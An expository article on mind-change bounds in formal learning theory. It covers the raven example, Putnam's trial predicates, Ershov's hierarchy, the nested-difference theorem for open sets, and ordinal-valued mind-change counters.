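# Mind-change bounds: how many times a reliable method of inquiry may have to reverse its verdict

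## Convergence to the truth and what counts as a change of mind

A mind-change bound is a limit on how many times a method of inquiry may have to withdraw an answer before it settles on the right one. The concept comes from formal learning theory, a field between philosophy and computer science that studies which rules for drawing conclusions from observations lead to the truth, and how efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) presents the field as an analysis of means and ends, in which theorists study which method attains a given set of goals for a particular question. They do not look for one scientific method that suits every question, or for axioms of rational belief.

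Finitely many observations seldom entail a general law, so anyone who generalizes from them may be wrong. Learning theorists accept this and ask only that a method eventually reach the right answer and keep it. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, calls the wider tradition convergentism and traces it to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The mathematical form of the idea goes back to Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, who also counted the trials. Mark Gold arrived at it independently, and his *Limiting recursion* appeared in the same journal issue.

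### Are all ravens black?

An ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines one raven after another, without end. Each observation is either "black" or "nonblack", and an endless sequence of these observations is called a data stream. Exactly one data stream consists entirely of "black" observations.

Here "all ravens are black" means "all ravens that are ever observed are black", since a white raven that is never observed does not affect any stream. This restriction makes the problem easier than the everyday one. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, calls the everyday inference from many black ravens to all ravens being black "enumerative induction in its full strength", and complains that work in statistics, econometrics, computer science and formal epistemology has done almost nothing to justify it.

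A method is a rule that assigns an output to every finite sequence of observations. The output is either an answer to the question or "?", which means "no answer yet". Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, stresses how little this definition assumes. A method may be a computer program, a scientist's habit or a rule that no computer could follow. Its output may stand for a belief, a working assumption or some other attitude.

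The ornithologist's background assumptions are the set of data streams that, for all she knows, may occur. In the raven example, they include every possible sequence of black and nonblack. A method converges to an answer on a stream if from some time on it gives only that answer, and it is reliable if it converges to the correct answer on every stream that the background assumptions allow. Learning theorists call this convergence in the limit. A method may converge without any sign that it has done so. William James made this point about inquiry in general with the image of a bell that never rings to announce the truth.

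A bold method answers "all ravens are black" after the first black raven and keeps this answer unless a nonblack raven turns up, when it switches permanently to "not all ravens are black." If every observed raven is black, the method is right from the start. If one is nonblack, it appears after finitely many observations, and the method is right from then on. The bold method is therefore reliable, and it withdraws an answer at most once on any stream.

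A skeptical method never goes beyond the evidence. It outputs "?" as long as only black ravens have appeared, and "not all ravens are black" once a nonblack one has, so it never gives a false answer. But on the all-black stream it outputs "?" forever, and the ornithologist never gets an answer to her question. The method is therefore not reliable, because it does not converge to the correct answer on that stream. The skeptic is still right that the next raven could be white, however many black ones came before it.

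A contrary method predicts a nonblack raven as long as every raven observed so far is black. If it never switched, it would fail on the all-black stream, so a reliable version must switch to "all ravens are black" at some point, say after 100 black ravens. That switch is one withdrawal, and if the next raven is white, the method must make a second. Switching later does not help, because however late the method switches, some stream has its first nonblack raven after that.

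No reliable method can guarantee that it will never withdraw an answer. On the all-black stream, any reliable method must at some time answer "all ravens are black". Some other stream is identical up to that time but contains a nonblack raven later, and on that stream the method must withdraw its answer. The best possible guarantee for this question is therefore at most one withdrawal, which the bold method achieves.

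### The definition of a mind change

The exact definition is in a supplement to the encyclopedia article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*. Write δ for a method, ε for a data stream and ε|n for the first n observations in that stream, so that δ(ε|n) is the method's output after n observations. The method changes its mind at time n+1 on ε if and only if

δ(ε|n) ≠ ? and δ(ε|n) ≠ δ(ε|n+1).

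A mind change occurs when the previous output was a real answer and the new output differs from it. The number of mind changes on a stream is the number of times this happens.

Moving from "?" (no opinion) to an answer does not count as a mind change, because it takes nothing back. Suppose an ornithologist outputs "?" until she has seen 100 black ravens, then answers "all ravens are black", and then sees a white raven and corrects herself. Her output has changed twice, but she has withdrawn only one answer. If both changes counted, she would score as badly as the contrary method, and the count would penalize every method that waits for more evidence. Retreating from "all ravens are black" to "?" does count, because she has dropped an answer, but a later step from "?" to "not all ravens are black" adds nothing to the count.

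Mind changes are easy to confuse with two other measures of performance, errors and convergence time. A method makes an error at time n if its answer at that time is false. Read literally, the supplement's formula also counts "?" as an error, since "?" is not the correct hypothesis, but the figures here count only false answers. The convergence time is the earliest time from which the output never changes again. If the first 999 ravens are black and the thousandth is white, the bold method makes 999 errors and has a convergence time of 1,000, but it changes its mind only once. On the same stream, the contrary method that switches its answer after 100 black ravens makes only 900 errors, because its first 99 answers are true. Its convergence time is also 1,000, but it changes its mind twice.

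### Counting the worst case

The number of mind changes a method makes depends on the data stream it receives. A method succeeds with at most n mind changes if it is reliable and makes n or fewer on every data stream that the background assumptions allow. This definition does not use probabilities, and a method that exceeds n on even one allowed stream fails to meet it, however low its average. The following table gives the number of mind changes for the methods described so far.

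| Method | All ravens black | First nonblack raven is the 5th | First nonblack raven is the 1,000th | Most on any stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Waits for 100 black ravens, then generalizes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrary, gives in after 100 black ravens | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Skeptical (not reliable) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the fifth raven is white, the contrary method does better than the bold one. A defender of the contrary method could point to that stream, but it does not count in a worst-case comparison.

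Methods can instead be compared stream by stream, with a method rejected only if some reliable rival never does worse and sometimes does better. Applied to mind changes, this standard rejects too many methods. A method that waits for 101 black ravens before generalizing never makes more mind changes than one that waits for 100, and it makes one fewer when the 101st raven is white. Waiting for 102 is better still, and the series continues without end towards the skeptical method, which never changes its mind because it never answers the question. Schulte reports that a reliable method can be unbeatable in this sense only if the data are sure to entail the correct answer eventually, in which case there was no real problem of induction. He reports the same limitation for worst-case convergence time. In the raven example, the number of mind changes has an upper limit, but the convergence time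 and the number of errors do not, because the first white raven can come arbitrarily late.

A bound on the number of changes is also a stronger guarantee than that the changes will stop. Suppose an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, and wants to know which. The encyclopedia describes a reliable method: keep the current answer until more than 70 per cent of the observed swans have the other color, then switch. On each allowed stream of observations, the method eventually stops switching. But neither this method nor any other reliable one has a maximum number of switches that holds across all streams. Any reliable method must answer "white" after a long enough run of white swans and "black" after a long enough run of black ones following that, and the runs can alternate any number of times before one color takes over for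 good.

Conversely, Namachivayam (2026) proves in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* that any method that answers only yes or no, and has a bound on its switches, converges to some answer in every possible world. Such a method has at most n switches if its answer never alternates more than n times as the evidence grows stronger, so a method that never settled would exceed any bound. The answer may still be wrong, so reliability is a separate requirement.

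Every bound depends on the background assumptions. If the ornithologist knew that, if there were any nonblack ravens, one would appear among the first 1,000, she could output "?" until she had seen those 1,000, then give the answer and never change her mind. Learning theorists call this finite identification or conclusive learning. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) contrasts convergence in the limit with finite identification, in which the learner has only one chance to give the correct answer and must know that it is true when giving it.

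### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

The bold method needs at most one mind change because one of the two answers is verifiable and the other is refutable. A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations eventually entail it, given the background assumptions. It is refutable if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations eventually contradict it. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable because, if it is true, a nonblack raven is eventually observed. It is not refutable because, if it is false, every observed raven is black, and no finite number of black ravens contradicts it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. "The first raven is black" is both, and "All but finitely many swans are white" is neither.

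These words resemble terms that philosophers of science already use, but their meanings differ somewhat. Karl Popper counted a hypothesis as falsifiable if it could conflict with some conceivable observation. The encyclopedia gives the example "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". This passes Popper's test because a white first raven would contradict it. But if all ravens are black, the hypothesis is false and no observation will ever refute it, so it is not refutable in the sense used here. Popper also wanted to separate science from pseudo-science, whereas learning theorists want to know what kind of success is possible on a given question.

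A disjunction of verifiable hypotheses, even an infinite one, is verifiable, because evidence that entails one of the hypotheses also entails the disjunction. A conjunction of finitely many verifiable hypotheses is also verifiable, because if all of them are true, the evidence will entail all of them by some finite time. Open sets in topology follow the same rules: any union of open sets is open, and so is any intersection of finitely many. A hypothesis is refutable exactly when its negation is verifiable, so refutable hypotheses behave like closed sets, the complements of open sets.

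### The complaint about the short run

Convergence in the limit guarantees something only about the long run, but people have to form their beliefs in the short run. This complaint arose over Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach argued in 1938 that the "straight rule", which projects the observed frequency of an event into the future, must approach the true long-run frequency if there is one, but infinitely many other rules do so too. Schulte gives the example of a rule that sets the probability of heads at 1 for the first 1,000 tosses of a coin, whatever the outcomes, and then follows the straight rule. Salmon, who was Reichenbach's student, said that the argument ends up justifying "too wide a variety of rules". The usual reference for the complaint is Salmon (1991), in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, although he did not consider it fatal and held that Reichenbach's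 program can succeed with certain additional considerations.

The complaint applies to every question that has a reliable method. Given any such method, any finite run of observations and any answer, however absurd, we can build a second method that gives that answer on exactly that run and copies the first method everywhere else. Both methods converge to the same answers, so the second is reliable too. Reliability alone therefore doesn't rule out any answer on any finite run of observations.

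Learning theorists reply by adding a goal. Suppose the ornithologist wants a reliable method with the lowest possible bound, which is one mind change. If she answers "not all ravens are black" after a run of black ravens, she could be forced to change her mind twice, as with the contrary method. She may therefore answer only "all ravens are black" or "?". This rules out the absurd answer without assuming that nature is uniform or that black ravens are likely. A similar argument rules out Nelson Goodman's "grue" hypotheses, which say that emeralds are green up to some date and blue afterwards.

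This determines what the ornithologist may conclude, but not when. A method that waits for a million black ravens has the same mind-change bound as the bold method. Schulte resolves this by also requiring speed, meaning that no other reliable method converges at least as early on every stream and earlier on some. Under that standard a method may never output "?", because suspending judgment delays convergence. In the raven example, only the bold method meets both requirements.

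The reply counts against the contrary method only for someone who wants to avoid changing their mind. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) treats steady convergence as an aim in its own right, and there are old reasons to do so. Plato held in the *Meno* that true opinion is worth little until something ties it down, and Thomas Kuhn pointed to the burden on scientists of replacing a theory. Namachivayam imagines researchers whose laboratories let them retract only a limited number of times before they must stop.

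It also gives no reason to think that the current answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* classes formal learning theory as an extension of Reichenbach's program because it recommends methods for what they achieve overall, with no guarantee that their output at any given stage is close to the truth. The theory does not answer philosophers such as Laurence BonJour, who ask whether there is reason to think an inductive conclusion is likely to be true. An ornithologist who has seen a thousand black ravens knows from the bound that she will have to retract at most once, but not whether she will have to retract at all.

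## Yes-or-no questions that need a fixed number of reversals

An ornithologist can settle whether all ravens are black with at most one reversal, but many yes-or-no questions need more. When a fixed number is enough, a theorem relates that number to how the hypothesis is built from verifiable ones. The idea comes from mathematical logic, where Putnam counted the reversals of computer programs.

### Programs that may correct themselves

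An ordinary decision procedure takes a whole number as input and halts with a correct yes or no. Putnam relaxed this by letting a procedure print several answers, of which only the last has to be correct. He also did not require that the user be able to tell whether an answer is the last.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it ever halts. A procedure of Putnam's kind can do so with at most one reversal. It prints "no", runs the program, and prints "yes" if the program halts. If the program runs forever, "no" is correct from the start, but the user never learns that it is final, just as the ornithologist who sees only black ravens never learns that no white one is coming. Putnam described such questions as decidable by "empirical" means, since someone who always trusts the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes.

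He then asked what changes if the number of reversals has a limit. Let f(x, y) be the answer that a program gives about the number x at stage y, with 1 for yes. A property P is a k-trial predicate if some computable f meets two conditions:

- P(x) holds if and only if f(x, y) = 1 for all sufficiently large y.
- For each x, there are at most k stages y at which f(x, y) ≠ f(x, y+1).

The number k has to be the same for every x. A procedure does not qualify if it settles on every input but the number of reversals has no maximum across inputs.

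Putnam proved that a property is k-trial for some k if and only if it can be built from finitely many recursively enumerable sets using "and", "or" and "not". A set is recursively enumerable if some program lists all its members and nothing else, in any order. A number in the set eventually appears on the list, but a number that hasn't appeared yet may or may not be in the set. Recursively enumerable sets are therefore the computing counterpart of verifiable hypotheses.

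In *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models*, Goldfarb (2025) explains one half of the proof with an example where k is 2. Given a program that changes its answer at most twice, a number has the property in three cases: the answer changes twice and is yes after the second change; it changes exactly once and is yes after that change; or it never changes and is yes at the start. "The answer changes at least twice" is a recursively enumerable condition, because anyone can run the program and wait for the second change. "It changes exactly once" means that it changes at least once but not at least twice, which combines one recursively enumerable condition with the negation of another. All three cases can therefore be built from recursively enumerable sets with "and", "or" and "not".

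For the other half, Putnam wrote the property as

(A₁ − B₁) ∪ (A₂ − B₂) ∪ … ∪ (Aₙ − Bₙ),

where every A and B is recursively enumerable and A − B means "in A but not in B". The procedure runs all the listing programs side by side. It answers yes whenever the number has turned up in some Aᵢ but not, so far, in the matching Bᵢ. Each pair can switch the answer to yes once and back to no once, so there are at most 2n changes.

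Putnam needed this theorem for a problem in logic. Andrzej Mostowski had looked without success for a consistent formula of predicate logic that is not true under any interpretation of a certain simple kind. In these interpretations, the objects are the whole numbers and every predicate is a combination of recursively enumerable ones. Putnam proved that no formula without the identity sign fits this description. In 1969 he and Gustav Hensel extended the result to theories with identity that can be true of infinitely many objects. Goldfarb calls their paper "nearly unreadable" and supplies a complete proof, in which a program decides each predicate with at most twice as many changes as the predicate has places. Goldfarb leaves open whether some fixed number of changes would be enough for all predicates, however many places they have.

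### Ershov's hierarchy

Putnam's theorem treats all values of k together. Ershov (1968), in *A hierarchy of sets. I*, separated them into levels. *Approximating approximate reasoning* (2021) defines the finite levels: a set is n-c.e. if some computable procedure, for every number, starts with "no", changes its answer at most n times, and converges to the right answer. "C.e." stands for "computably enumerable", a newer name for "recursively enumerable".

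The 1-c.e. sets are the recursively enumerable ones, as Lempp notes in *A Survey of Results on the d.c.e. and n-c.e. Degrees*, and the 2-c.e. sets are the differences of two such sets. For example, the programs that print exactly one line of text form a 2-c.e. set. A procedure can answer "no" until the program prints a line, then "yes", and then "no" again if it prints another.

Lempp credits this definition to Putnam, but Putnam's own version does not require the first answer to be "no", and this can change the count. For example, "never halts" is a 1-trial predicate in Putnam's sense, because a procedure can start with "yes" and change its answer once if the program halts. A procedure that has to start with "no" needs two changes, one to reach "yes" and another to return to "no" if the program halts, so the set of programs that never halt is 2-c.e. but not 1-c.e.

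If a set is n-c.e., then it and its complement are both (n+1)-c.e., because one extra change is enough to make up for starting with the other answer. Ershov also proved that allowing one more change always brings in new sets. For every n from 1 upwards, he found an n-c.e. set whose complement is not n-c.e., and to which every other n-c.e. set can be reduced by a computable translation. He extended the hierarchy past the finite levels by counting changes with infinite ordinals, a definition that *Degree Spectra of Relations on a Cone* (2014) restates.

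Ershov's levels also sharpen Putnam's theorem. For an even number of changes 2m, the sets are those of the form (W₁ − W₂) ∪ … ∪ (W₂ₘ₋₁ − W₂ₘ), where every W is recursively enumerable. For an odd number, the union includes one more set W, with nothing subtracted from it. Once a number appears in this last W, the procedure can answer "yes" and never has to withdraw it.

### Nested differences of verifiable hypotheses

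Putnam's procedures get their evidence by running a program. The philosopher Kevin Kelly counted mind changes for methods that observe the world instead in his book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), whose third chapter covers decision with n mind changes. Verifiable hypotheses replace recursively enumerable sets, and the method can be any rule, computable or not. Schulte and Juhl's *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (1996) is a short introduction to this approach. It treats a hypothesis as the set of data streams on which it is true, so a verifiable hypothesis is an open set and topology applies directly.

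The theorem concerns a series of open sets O₀, O₁, …, Oₙ, each of which lies inside the one before. "At least one failure", "at least two failures" and "at least three failures" form such a series, because every data stream with three failures also has two, and every stream with two has one. The nested difference of the series is

O₀ \ (O₁ \ (O₂ \ … Oₙ)),

where the backslash means "but not". With three sets, a stream that lies only in O₀ belongs to the nested difference. A stream that lies in O₀ and O₁ but not O₂ does not belong, and a stream that lies in all three does. In general, a stream belongs if the last set of the series that contains it has an even number, counting O₀ as even.

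The central theorem, as Namachivayam states it, is that an inquirer can decide a hypothesis in the limit with at most n reversals after the first yes if and only if the hypothesis is a nested difference of n+1 descending open sets. An initial change from no to yes does not count as a reversal. He presents the theorem as a standard result and credits the question to Putnam and its topological form to Kelly. The methods he considers output only yes or no and never suspend judgment.

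When n = 0, no reversal may follow a yes, so the inquirer can say yes only when the evidence entails the hypothesis. She must also eventually say yes whenever the hypothesis is true. She can meet both requirements only if the hypothesis is verifiable, which means that it is a single open set.

### Why the theorem holds

If the hypothesis is a nested difference of O₀, …, Oₙ, the following method decides it. After each observation, the method finds the highest-numbered set that the evidence so far entails. It outputs yes if that set's number is even, and no if the number is odd or the evidence entails none of the sets.

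This method makes at most n reversals after its first yes. Evidence accumulates, so once it entails a set, it continues to entail it, and the highest number never falls. Each reversal requires that number to rise. The number is at least 0 at the first yes and cannot exceed n, so it can rise at most n times.

The method also converges to the right answer. If Oₖ is the last set that contains a data stream, then finitely many observations from the stream entail Oₖ, because Oₖ is open. No observations from the stream entail Oₖ₊₁, because the stream lies outside it and true evidence cannot entail a falsehood. From some point on, Oₖ is therefore the highest-numbered set that the observations entail, and the method answers yes forever if k is even and no forever if k is odd. If a stream lies in none of the sets, the method always answers no. In every case, the answer matches the nested difference.

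For the converse, suppose a method decides the hypothesis with at most n reversals after a yes. We construct the open sets from its answers. Let O₀ be the set of data streams on which the method ever answers yes, O₁ the set on which it answers yes and later no, O₂ the set on which it answers yes, later no and later yes again, and so on. Each set is open because the pattern of answers is complete after finitely many observations, and every stream that begins with those observations produces the same pattern. Each set contains the next. The set Oₙ₊₁ is empty, because on any stream in it the method would reverse n+1 times after a yes.

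Now take a stream whose last set is Oₖ, with k even. The method completes its pattern on this stream with a yes and never answers no afterward, because a no would put the stream in Oₖ₊₁. It therefore converges to yes, and since it is reliable, the hypothesis is true. If k is odd, the same reasoning shows that the method converges to no and the hypothesis is false. If the stream lies in none of the sets, the method never answers yes, so the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is thus true on exactly the streams whose last set has an even index, which makes it the nested difference of O₀, …, Oₙ.

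Swapping the two answers gives a matching theorem for counts that begin at the first no. An inquirer can decide a hypothesis with at most n reversals after first saying no if and only if the hypothesis's negation is a nested difference of n+1 descending open sets.

Higuchi and Kihara (2012), in *Inside the Muchnik Degrees I*, find a similar structure where the answer is not just yes or no. A program can learn a function on data streams with a bounded number of mind changes exactly when the function splits into finitely many computable pieces, each defined on a difference of two closed sets of a computable kind. Their opening example of a noncomputable function rounds a real number down to a whole number. A program given ever better approximations to a number near 2 may never be able to tell whether the number is 2 or slightly less. But it can answer "2" and switch to "1" if an approximation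 shows that the number is below 2, so it needs at most one mind change.

### Exactly two failures

An engineer inspects a pump every day, forever, and records whether it has failed. She wants to know whether she will observe exactly two failures. This hypothesis is not verifiable, because a third failure may still come after the second. It is not refutable either, because if she has seen fewer than two failures, the missing ones may still come.

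Let O₀ be "at least two failures" and O₁ "at least three failures". Both are verifiable, O₁ lies inside O₀, and "exactly two failures" is O₀ but not O₁. The method from the proof gives these answers:

| Failures so far | Highest-numbered set the evidence entails | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | No |
| 2 | O₀ (at least two) | Yes |
| 3 or more | O₁ (at least three) | No |

The engineer starts with no, switches to yes at the second failure and returns to no at the third. She reverses once after her first yes, which is the number the theorem allows for two open sets, and twice counting from the start of the inquiry.

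The number of reversals, counted from the beginning, depends on the starting verdict. Suppose the engineer starts with yes, perhaps because pumps of this type usually fail twice. If no failures come, the hypothesis is false, so she must eventually switch to no. Two failures may then take her back to yes, and a third to no. She may therefore need three reversals, while a colleague who starts with no needs at most two. For "no failures will be observed", an engineer who starts with yes needs at most one reversal, and one who starts with no may need two. Namachivayam therefore distinguishes "after saying yes" from "starting from yes", which applies when the method has to answer before any observation.

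Schulte and Juhl describe a hypothesis with the same structure, "there are between one and three other intelligent life forms in the universe". A reliable method is to answer "false" until a space mission finds one, "true" while it has found one, two or three, and "false" for good once it finds a fourth, which takes at most two reversals.

When the truth of a hypothesis depends only on the total number of failures, the bound is the number of times the hypothesis switches between true and false as that total increases from 0. For example, "exactly two failures" is false for totals of 0 and 1, true for 2, and false for every larger total, so its bound is two reversals. The best starting verdict is the one that is correct for 0 failures, and starting with the other adds a reversal.

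Namachivayam uses hypotheses of this kind to show that combining simple hypotheses can raise the bound. "Between 1 and 5 failures" and "between 7 and 13 failures" need two reversals each, starting from no. Their disjunction needs four, because its truth value changes at 1, 6, 7 and 14. If we also require the number to be between 3 and 9 or between 11 and 15, only 3 to 5, 7 to 9 and 11 to 13 remain, and the bound rises to six.

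### Why no cleverer method does better

The parity method shows that two reversals are enough for "exactly two failures". Learning theorists use a forcing argument to show that no reliable method can guarantee fewer. They imagine a demon who chooses the observations one by one, sees every answer the method gives, and holds back the decisive observation until the method has committed to an answer.

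For the pump, the demon first shows days without failure until the method answers no. The method must eventually do so, because otherwise the pump never fails, the hypothesis is false, and the method has not converged to no. Next the demon shows two failures and then only days without failure until the method answers yes. The method must eventually do this too, because otherwise the pump fails exactly twice, the hypothesis is true, and the method has not converged to yes. Finally the demon shows a third failure and waits for the method to return to no. The method has now answered no, yes and no, which makes two reversals, or three if its first answer was yes.

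A method is a fixed rule, so its answers to every possible run of observations are settled in advance. The demon's choices therefore pick out one particular data stream, and that stream alone rules out a better guarantee, whether or not a demon exists. As with the ravens, waiting longer before answering does not help.

The demon succeeds because the evidence at each step is still consistent with the possibility it needs next. Schulte and Juhl express this with limit points. A data stream is a limit point of a hypothesis if no finite part of the stream refutes the hypothesis. The stream without failures is a limit point of "exactly two failures", since two failures may always come later. Every stream with exactly two failures is a limit point of "at least three failures", since a third may always follow. The demon starts with no failures, then presents two and later a third, forcing a reversal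 each time.

As with the ravens, a deadline reduces the number of reversals needed. If the engineer knows that any third failure would come within 1,000 days of the second, "exactly two failures" is verifiable, and one reversal is enough.

### Collateral that dips and recovers

Namachivayam applies the count to a financial agreement. Alice has agreed to keep assets of a certain value in an account as collateral for Bob. The account starts with enough, and Bob can see at every later step whether it has enough. He wants to know whether the account will always have enough from some point on, however often it falls short before then.

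No method decides this in the limit. A demon can keep the account full until Bob answers yes, then keep it short until he answers no, then fill it again, and so on. If Bob ever stops changing his answer, the account stays as it is and his answer is wrong. If he never stops, the account falls short infinitely often, so the hypothesis is false, but Bob never settles on no.

Schulte and Juhl use the same argument for an older question in physics, whether there are only finitely many kinds of elementary particle. Their demon presents new particles until the method conjectures that there are infinitely many kinds, and then presents none until the method conjectures that there are finitely many. They also state that, in general, a hypothesis is decidable in the limit if and only if both it and its negation are disjunctions of refutable hypotheses. The disjunctions may be infinite, provided their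 members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. "Finitely many kinds" is such a disjunction, because it amounts to "none, or at most one, or at most two, …", and each of these is refutable. Its negation, "infinitely many kinds", is not, so the hypothesis fails the condition.

Bob can decide a narrower hypothesis, "the account dips below the required value at most k times, but eventually always has enough". With k = 2, for example, Bob starts with yes. At the first dip he switches to no, because the account may never recover, and when it does recover he returns to yes. He reverses twice more for the second dip and recovery. A third dip makes the hypothesis false whatever happens later, so he switches to no for good, which is his fifth reversal. In general, he reverses twice for each of the k permitted dips and once for the dip that breaks the limit, for a total of 2k + 1 starting from yes.

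The theorem gives the same number. It uses 2k + 1 descending open sets: "at least one dip", "at least one dip and a recovery from it", "at least two dips", and so on up to "at least k + 1 dips". The hypothesis is false exactly when the last set that contains the stream is one whose description ends with a dip. Bob cannot do better than 2k + 1, because a demon can keep the account down until he says no and up until he says yes. With k = 0 the hypothesis is "the account never dips", which is refutable and needs one reversal, like "all ravens are black". The count would be the same for a verdict that a system is safe, if faults can overturn the verdict and repairs can restore it.

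The narrower hypothesis can give Bob knowledge that he could not get by asking his original question. Suppose he is willing to make five reversals, and the account dips once and then recovers for good. "At most two dips, then always enough" is true, and Bob converges to yes on it. It entails that the account eventually always has enough, so he also has a stable true belief about that. But he misses some truths. If the account dips three times and then stays full, Bob settles on no for the narrower hypothesis, even though the collateral is good from then on. He never settles on yes for an account that keeps falling short, but no choice of k covers every possible recovery.

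Namachivayam studies groups whose members cannot communicate, and calls the number of reversals that an inquirer is willing to make their switching tolerance. In his example, scientists run different experiments, and each may either affirm a hypothesis or suspend judgment. Each scientist's laboratory limits how often they may change position after first affirming the hypothesis. The scientists want a guarantee that they will all converge to the same position and will never converge to affirming something false. Namachivayam proves that they can have this guarantee, and all affirm the hypothesis in at least one possible world, if and only if some non-empty set of worlds meets two conditions. The hypothesis must be true in every world in the set, and for each scientist the set must be a nested difference of descending sets that are open relative to that scientist's own evidence, with one more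 set than the scientist's tolerance. Everybody then converges to affirming the hypothesis in exactly these worlds. A scientist with a low tolerance can therefore limit what the whole group can agree on, even if the others are willing to change their minds many times.

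## Counting with infinite ordinals when no fixed number suffices

For some questions, no fixed number of mind changes is enough for every data stream, but the inquirer still learns along the way how many changes may remain. Learning theorists count these changes with ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers.

Suppose someone picks a whole number i and lists all the whole numbers from i upwards, in any order and with any repetitions. An inquirer who reads the list wants to know which set it comes from: {0, 1, 2, …}, {1, 2, 3, …}, {2, 3, 4, …} and so on. Learning theorists call such sets languages, because a whole number can encode a sentence. They call the list positive data, because it shows only what belongs to the language.

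A simple method outputs "?" until the first number appears and from then on conjectures the set that starts at the smallest number so far. If the first number is 5, it conjectures {5, 6, 7, …}. It changes its answer only when a smaller number appears, which can happen at most five times. Once i, the smallest number in the true set, has appeared, the answer is correct and never changes.

No whole number limits the changes on all lists, for this method or any other, because a demon can force k changes for any k. The demon lists k, k+1, k+2, … until the method conjectures {k, k+1, …}, as it eventually must. The demon then adds k−1 and continues with larger numbers until the method conjectures {k−1, k, …}, and so on down to 0. *Inductive Inference and Constructive Ordinals* (Ambainis, 1997) gives this class as an example of a question whose limit on mind changes varies from list to list.

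### Ordinals and their arithmetic

The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2, … and is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. The ordinal ω·2 comes after all of these, ω·3 comes later, and ω² comes after every ω·n. The powers ω³, ω⁴, … lead up to ω^ω, and the exponents can themselves contain ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the first beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

Each ordinal describes a way of arranging things in a row. The row 0, 1, 2, … has the type ω, and a row with one more item after all of these has the type ω+1. Adding two ordinals means putting the second row after the first. The order matters, because one extra item in front of 0, 1, 2, … leaves a row of the same type, so 1+ω = ω, which is smaller than ω+1. Similarly, ω·2 is two copies of the row 0, 1, 2, … placed end to end, but 2·ω is an endless row of pairs, which has the type ω.

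An ordinal such as 7 or ω+3 has an immediate predecessor and is called a successor. Ordinals such as ω, ω·2 and ω² have none and are called limits. Anyone counting down from ω has to jump to a whole number, which can be as large as they like, but only finitely many steps remain from there.

### The mind-change counter

A mind-change counter assigns an ordinal to every finite sequence of observations. It must meet two conditions: it never rises as observations come in, and it falls whenever the method changes its mind. If c is the counter, σ a sequence of observations and σ⁻ the same sequence without its last observation, then

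c(σ) ≤ c(σ⁻), and c(σ) < c(σ⁻) if the method changes its mind at σ.

A method has the mind-change bound α if it is reliable and has a counter that starts at α. Luo and Schulte's *Mind Change Efficient Learning* states only the second condition, but the first is needed too, because a counter that could go back up between changes would not limit the number of changes.

For the listed numbers, Luo and Schulte start the counter at ω and then set it to the smallest number so far. If the list begins 5, 9, 3, 4, 0, the counter goes ω, 5, 5, 3, 3, 0. The method changes its mind twice, when 3 and 0 appear. No mind change occurs when the counter falls from ω to 5, because the method only moves from "?" to its first answer. A counter may fall by more than one step, as it does from 5 to 3.

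A fixed bound of n is the special case in which the counter starts at the whole number n. *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class* (2014) uses the same two conditions for yes-or-no questions about infinite sequences, but it requires every value of the counter to be below α and writes the bound as "< α mind changes". In these terms, a method whose counter starts at ω makes fewer than ω+1 mind changes.

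### What the larger ordinals permit

The engineer with the pump now wants to know how many times it will fail in total. She always answers with the number of failures so far, so she changes her mind each time the pump fails. A technician examines the pump when it fails and can guarantee a limit on further failures. The bound on her mind changes depends on when he has to give this limit and how often he may replace it.

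| Counter starts at | What the technician guarantees | One way the counter may run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At most three failures, known from the start | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| ω | A limit on further failures, given at the first failure | ω, 4, 3, 2, … |
| ω+2 | A limit on further failures, given at the third failure | ω+2, ω+1, ω, 6, 5, … |
| ω·2 | A limit given at the first failure, which he may replace once at a later failure | ω·2, ω+4, ω+3, 9, 8, … |
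| ω² | A limit given at the first failure, together with the number of times he may replace it | ω², ω·3+4, ω·3+3, ω·2+50, … |

With a bound of ω, the engineer doesn't need to know how many changes she will make until she makes her first. *Learning Correction Grammars* (Carlucci, Case and Jain, 2006) describes counting down from ω in the same way. If a learner changes its mind, it declares at the first change how many more it will make. Each 1 added to ω allows one more change before that declaration.

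With ω·2, the estimate may be wrong once. In the table, the technician first allows four more failures, but two failures later he replaces this with a limit of nine. With ω², he may replace the limit several times, but he has to say how many at the first failure. In the last row he allows himself three replacements, and the first uses up one ω. With ω³, he could also revise the number of replacements, as long as he said at the first failure how often he might do that.

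The engineer cannot improve on these bounds, because a demon can force every change and make the technician's numbers as large as it likes.

If she looks after two pumps, she can keep a single counter for both by adding like terms. For example, ω·2+3 and ω+5 give ω·3+8. Mathematicians call this the natural sum, and it falls whenever either counter falls. Ordinary addition would not work, because 3+ω and 2+ω both equal ω, so the sum could stay the same while the first counter fell from 3 to 2.

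### Why the changes must stop

An infinite bound never permits infinitely many mind changes on a single stream, because each change lowers the method's ordinal counter and no descending sequence of ordinals is infinite. For example, every ordinal below ω² has the form ω·m+a, where m and a are whole numbers. While m stays the same, a can fall only finitely often. When m falls, a may jump to any value, but m can also fall only finitely often.

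This argument applies even to streams that the background assumptions exclude, as long as each finite part of the stream is consistent with them. The question about white and black swans therefore has no ordinal bound either. A demon can make any reliable method switch forever by alternating long enough runs of the two colors. The background assumptions exclude the resulting stream, but each finite part of it is consistent with them, so a counter would have to keep falling forever. The class of all finite sets of numbers also lacks an ordinal bound, as Luo and Schulte note, although a method that conjectures exactly the numbers seen so far learns every set in it.

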